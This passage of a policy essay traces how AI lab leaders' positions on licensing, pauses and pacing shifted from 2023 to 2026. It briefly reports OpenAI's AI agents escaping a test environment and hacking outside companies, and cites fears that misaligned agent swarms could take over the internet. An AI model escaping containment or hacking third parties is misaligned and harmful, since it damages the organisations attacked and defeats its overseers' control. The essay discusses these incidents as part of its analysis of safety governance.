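Governments mostly set their thresholds where OpenAI had wanted them. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than those already released, and named GPT-4 as an example of a model they excluded. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and Biden's reporting threshold was roughly five times that. Only the EU set its threshold low enough to cover a model of GPT-4's size.

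### How much of this was the lab leaders' doing?

The EU changes are the best evidence that lobbying worked, because OpenAI asked for specific edits and legislators then made them. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to shift the strictest duties from those who build general-purpose systems to those who apply them to risky uses. The records can't show whether legislators would have made the same changes without OpenAI.

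It is harder to credit Altman with the idea of a licensing agency, or with its popularity in the Senate. Senator Peter Welch told the hearing that he had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before. Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a licence from a regulator. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included a licensing body and resembled FLI's proposal as well as Altman's. The next month, FLI and the youth group Encode Justice called for licensing in a joint letter, listed in Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*. Despite this support, Congress didn't pass a licensing law.

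Others had also raised Hassabis's ideas before he did. At the May hearing, Marcus called for a CERN for AI safety, and Senator Chris Coons suggested the UN's climate panel as a model. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had played a key role in drafting Executive Order 14110.

The lab leaders probably weren't the reason the idea of a pause failed in the Senate. Blumenthal and Booker dismissed it after Altman had spoken, so he may have influenced them, but they gave different reasons. Altman objected to a pause of fixed length, while Blumenthal worried about foreign adversaries and Booker said there was no one to enforce it. Hawley's question to Montgomery suggests he was more open to the idea.

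### Licensing without a law

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the release of frontier models, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown advanced hacking abilities. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones are covered, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

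Trump's order disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing or new statute. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". The government approved a broad launch in July.

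Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. He infers that OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, which is plausible, though the sequence of events doesn't prove it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the system de facto involuntary licensing, so the label isn't confined to Trump's opponents.

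Like the system Altman requested in 2023, this one lets officials keep a model above some capability threshold off the market. But Altman also wanted an agency with safety standards and independent auditors. The administration finished its framework in August and refused to publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The system also controls only the release of models, so a lab can still train one as large as it likes.

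Congress could replace this system with a statute. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers. None had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

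## Were the stated reasons sincere, and what does later conduct show?

Three explanations are plausible for why Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter in 2023. They may have objected in good faith to the particular pause FLI proposed. If so, we would expect them to have later backed a slowdown that outsiders could verify, that covered every leading lab and that depended on evidence of danger. Or they may have followed their companies' interests. In that case, we would expect them to have kept giving warnings that committed them to nothing and supporting rules that hurt rivals more, while resisting binding limits on themselves. Or competitive pressure may have made each unwilling to slow down unless the others did.

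Each explanation predicts the same signatures in 2023, so only later conduct can distinguish between them. The explanations also overlap, since an executive can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer the remedy that suits his company.

### The charges of marketing and regulatory capture

In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of "massive corporate lobbying". Futurism quotes him as saying they were attempting regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it should restrain. He thought their proposals would leave a few companies in control of AI and that open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, would be "regulated out of existence", according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*.

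Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had taught Altman at Stanford, made a similar charge. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large tech companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (Business Insider). He called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta was giving its Llama models away. But people with no models to sell had raised the problem of regulatory capture before he did. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus warned of rules that looked like action but only kept out "the little players", who couldn't afford to comply. Both warnings could be right without anyone lying, because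 a sincere request for regulation can still lead to a captured agency.

Altman had an answer at the same hearing. In Hendrix's transcript, he said that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", and on Google and the few other leaders, because a burden that OpenAI could handle might be too much for a smaller company. That would have protected start-ups, but not Meta, which was big enough to train frontier models and wanted to release them openly. A regulator can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a revocable licence works badly for open models. LeCun was right that licensing threatened his employer's approach, though most open-source AI would not have needed a licence at the high thresholds OpenAI suggested.

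Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, also told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". This is weak evidence, because demeanour is a poor guide to honesty and Altman could have been sincere about the danger while favouring a remedy that helped OpenAI.

Hassabis denied to CNBC that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He said people should discuss the rules early and not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening", NBC Chicago reported. His answer explains why he was discussing regulation in 2023, but it doesn't address LeCun's point about who would gain from it.

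Altman and Amodei held their views on AI risk before they had anything to sell, which counts against the related charge that their talk of extinction began as marketing to make their products sound powerful. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Their companies may still have profited from the warnings.

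### Two tests in 2025

In 2023, Altman asked senators for an agency that would license frontier models. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*).

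Cruz's wording invited that answer, since hardly anybody would defend something "heavy-handed". But Altman made no exception for the most capable models, the ones he had wanted licensed. Earlier in the hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell had asked the four witnesses whether the government's standards institute, NIST, needed to set standards for AI. The other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He did tell Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation wasn't enough and that "some policy is good", but said he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works.

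Altman's change of position on licensing is hard to explain as principle. He had told the Senate in 2023 that licensing was for later, more powerful systems, so the case for it should have grown stronger as the models improved. His main argument in 2025 was that if rules held American companies back, people would use products from elsewhere. But he had already warned Welch in 2023 that slowing American industry could let China get ahead, and he had asked for licensing anyway.

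The politics had changed much more than the argument for licensing. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, and Cruz regarded even "standards" as a code word for regulation. An executive acting in his company's interests might well propose a licence he could help design when Congress seemed likely to regulate, and drop the idea when it didn't. Competition with American rivals can't explain the reversal, because a federal approval process would have applied to all of them equally.

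None of the three men signed the statement FLI published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

This proposal had no fixed end date, so Altman's complaint about a "calendar clock pause" didn't apply to it, and it did not restrict existing models. But FLI had again named nobody to monitor compliance, and the proposal's condition of scientific consensus would be very hard to meet. A lab leader who thought that researchers learn to make AI safe by building it step by step could sincerely reject that condition. The refusals are therefore only modest evidence of self-interest, but they confirm that the three were more willing to endorse a warning about AI than a ban on what their companies were trying to build.

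### The employees' letter

By the summer of 2026, the labs were calling for ways to slow down. On 4 June, Anthropic asked for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, which no other frontier lab had explicitly done, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

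On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for doing this. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

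Amodei signed an open letter from frontier lab employees that called for being able to pace the frontier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* does not list Altman or Hassabis among the key signatories, though OpenAI endorsed the letter and Altman said the company had helped with its wording. Mowshowitz reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed.

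The employees wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This supports the competitive explanation, and it comes from people with less need than a chief executive to excuse their company's decisions. But as with the extinction statement, a lab could endorse the employees' statement and change nothing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the race to superintelligence, thought it was still "softpedaling" the danger.

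### What each leader did in 2026

Hassabis published his proposal two weeks before the employees' letter. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his proposed review body to FINRA, the organisation that American brokerage firms fund to police themselves under federal oversight. Labs would at first submit models for review voluntarily, and review could later become a condition of selling a model.

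Together with Hassabis's suggestion of a coordinated slowdown, this partly meets his own objections to the pause letter, since it provides a monitor and a way for labs to stop together. It is also the least strict of the three leaders' plans. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, like the regulator that certifies aircraft. Altman wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and could deny them access to frontier models and markets. A body that labs fund and that can't compel them at first is the kind most exposed to the capture Hawley described. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August, so there is little later conduct of his to test.

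**Altman** changed his position again. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that in late July Altman told reporters at the Capitol he was open to mandatory testing of models before release, though the "right version matters a lot". Altman said he "wouldn't use the word deceleration" but had discussed the need for pacing with the White House.

By then he had also acted. After OpenAI's own AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, he said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, at least partly. He had told the Senate in 2023 that he would do this if OpenAI found something it didn't understand, and he didn't wait for his rivals. The pause is therefore some of the best evidence for his good faith, but OpenAI had other reasons to stop. The break-in was public, and Nolan reports that several outside experts thought it might have crossed a threshold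 at which OpenAI's own safety policy required a pause.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than Altman. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reported that he didn't believe any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety work.

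On 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026).

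He also wrote that a pause "made little sense back then", in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, he argued, so studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This fits what Anthropic wrote in March 2023 about needing large models for safety research. But Amodei now wants the extra time for public deliberation too, and extra time would have been useful for that in the spring of 2023, when no government had yet set up an AI safety institute. Researchers could also have spent six months on the science of testing models, which Amodei told Congress in July 2023 was in its infancy.

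Anthropic then took some steps alone. It began giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and in November Amodei announced that the company would delay its next pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, by at least six weeks. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Most progress would continue during the delay because Anthropic's other research would continue. FLI's pause would have had the same weakness. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, pushing back the full automation of AI research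 by about two weeks if it stayed in force as progress accelerated.

So Amodei was willing to slow down before his competitors did, but by an amount that probably did Anthropic little harm. A leader under competitive pressure might do this, particularly if he was ahead and had some time to spare.

His proposals for legislation are better evidence against pure self-interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he supported compulsory risk assessments and tests, and government power to block internal training runs as well as releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him arguing that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that regulation shouldn't weaken companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would have argued the opposite on both points.

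Other parts of his position do suit Anthropic. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also called, according to the programmer Simon Willison, for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on a competitor's outputs. That would protect Anthropic's business as well as its security. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download.

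### How the 2026 proposals answer the objections of 2023

| Question | Objection to the pause letter | Proposals in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a slowdown? | A date, when it should be a failed safety test (Altman) | Tests that reveal major risks (Hassabis). AI that is speeding up the development of its successors (Amodei) |
| Who verifies it? | Nobody could have monitored a moratorium (Hassabis) | Evaluators working inside each lab, then government agencies or testers they license (Amodei) |
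| What about China? | The whole world would have to stop (Hassabis) | Democratic countries coordinate and keep their export controls, while the US seeks limited agreements with China (Amodei) |
| What is the time for? | The models were too weak to learn from (Amodei, in 2026) | Research on aligning current models, and public debate (Amodei) |

The principled explanation best fits the leaders' positions on when a pause would be needed. Altman and Hassabis had both said that one might be necessary later, and Anthropic's 2023 policy required one if its safeguards weren't ready. When more worrying evidence appeared, the three became more willing to slow down. But they still didn't support the pause FLI had proposed. In November Amodei still called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly stronger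 model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

A speed limit also favors the leading lab more than a halt does. Labs that are behind can catch up if every lab stops at a fixed level of capability, but the order stays much the same if every lab slows by the same proportion. OpenAI led in 2023, and Altman rejected a halt. Karpf writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed pacing. Both positions make sense commercially as well as on safety grounds.

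The new answer on verification makes Hassabis's old objection look weaker. Giving evaluators a desk, a badge and a laptop required no new technology in 2023, when the Alignment Research Center had already tested GPT-4. Outsiders couldn't monitor a pause partly because the labs hadn't given them access. Coordination also faced a legal obstacle. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei wants government support. But Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption or a new law before addressing safety.

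The leaders now treat China as less of an obstacle in their arguments, although the race with it continues. ABC News reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared system for testing models would be harder, and a limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. FLI had said much the same about a six-month pause.

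Lifland thinks Amodei now worries too little about China. His group thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing tech executives' manifestos, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public. His larger objection is that companies shouldn't set their own pace at all. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose large fines.

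Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If Anthropic's own funders pay them well, they depend on the people they are checking. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

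Karpf overstates his case in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked for a federal agency that could block models, and his September essay called on governments to make other labs accept evaluators. But until such a law exists, Karpf is right that the arrangement is self-regulation, because Anthropic chose to let the evaluators in and can still ask them to leave.
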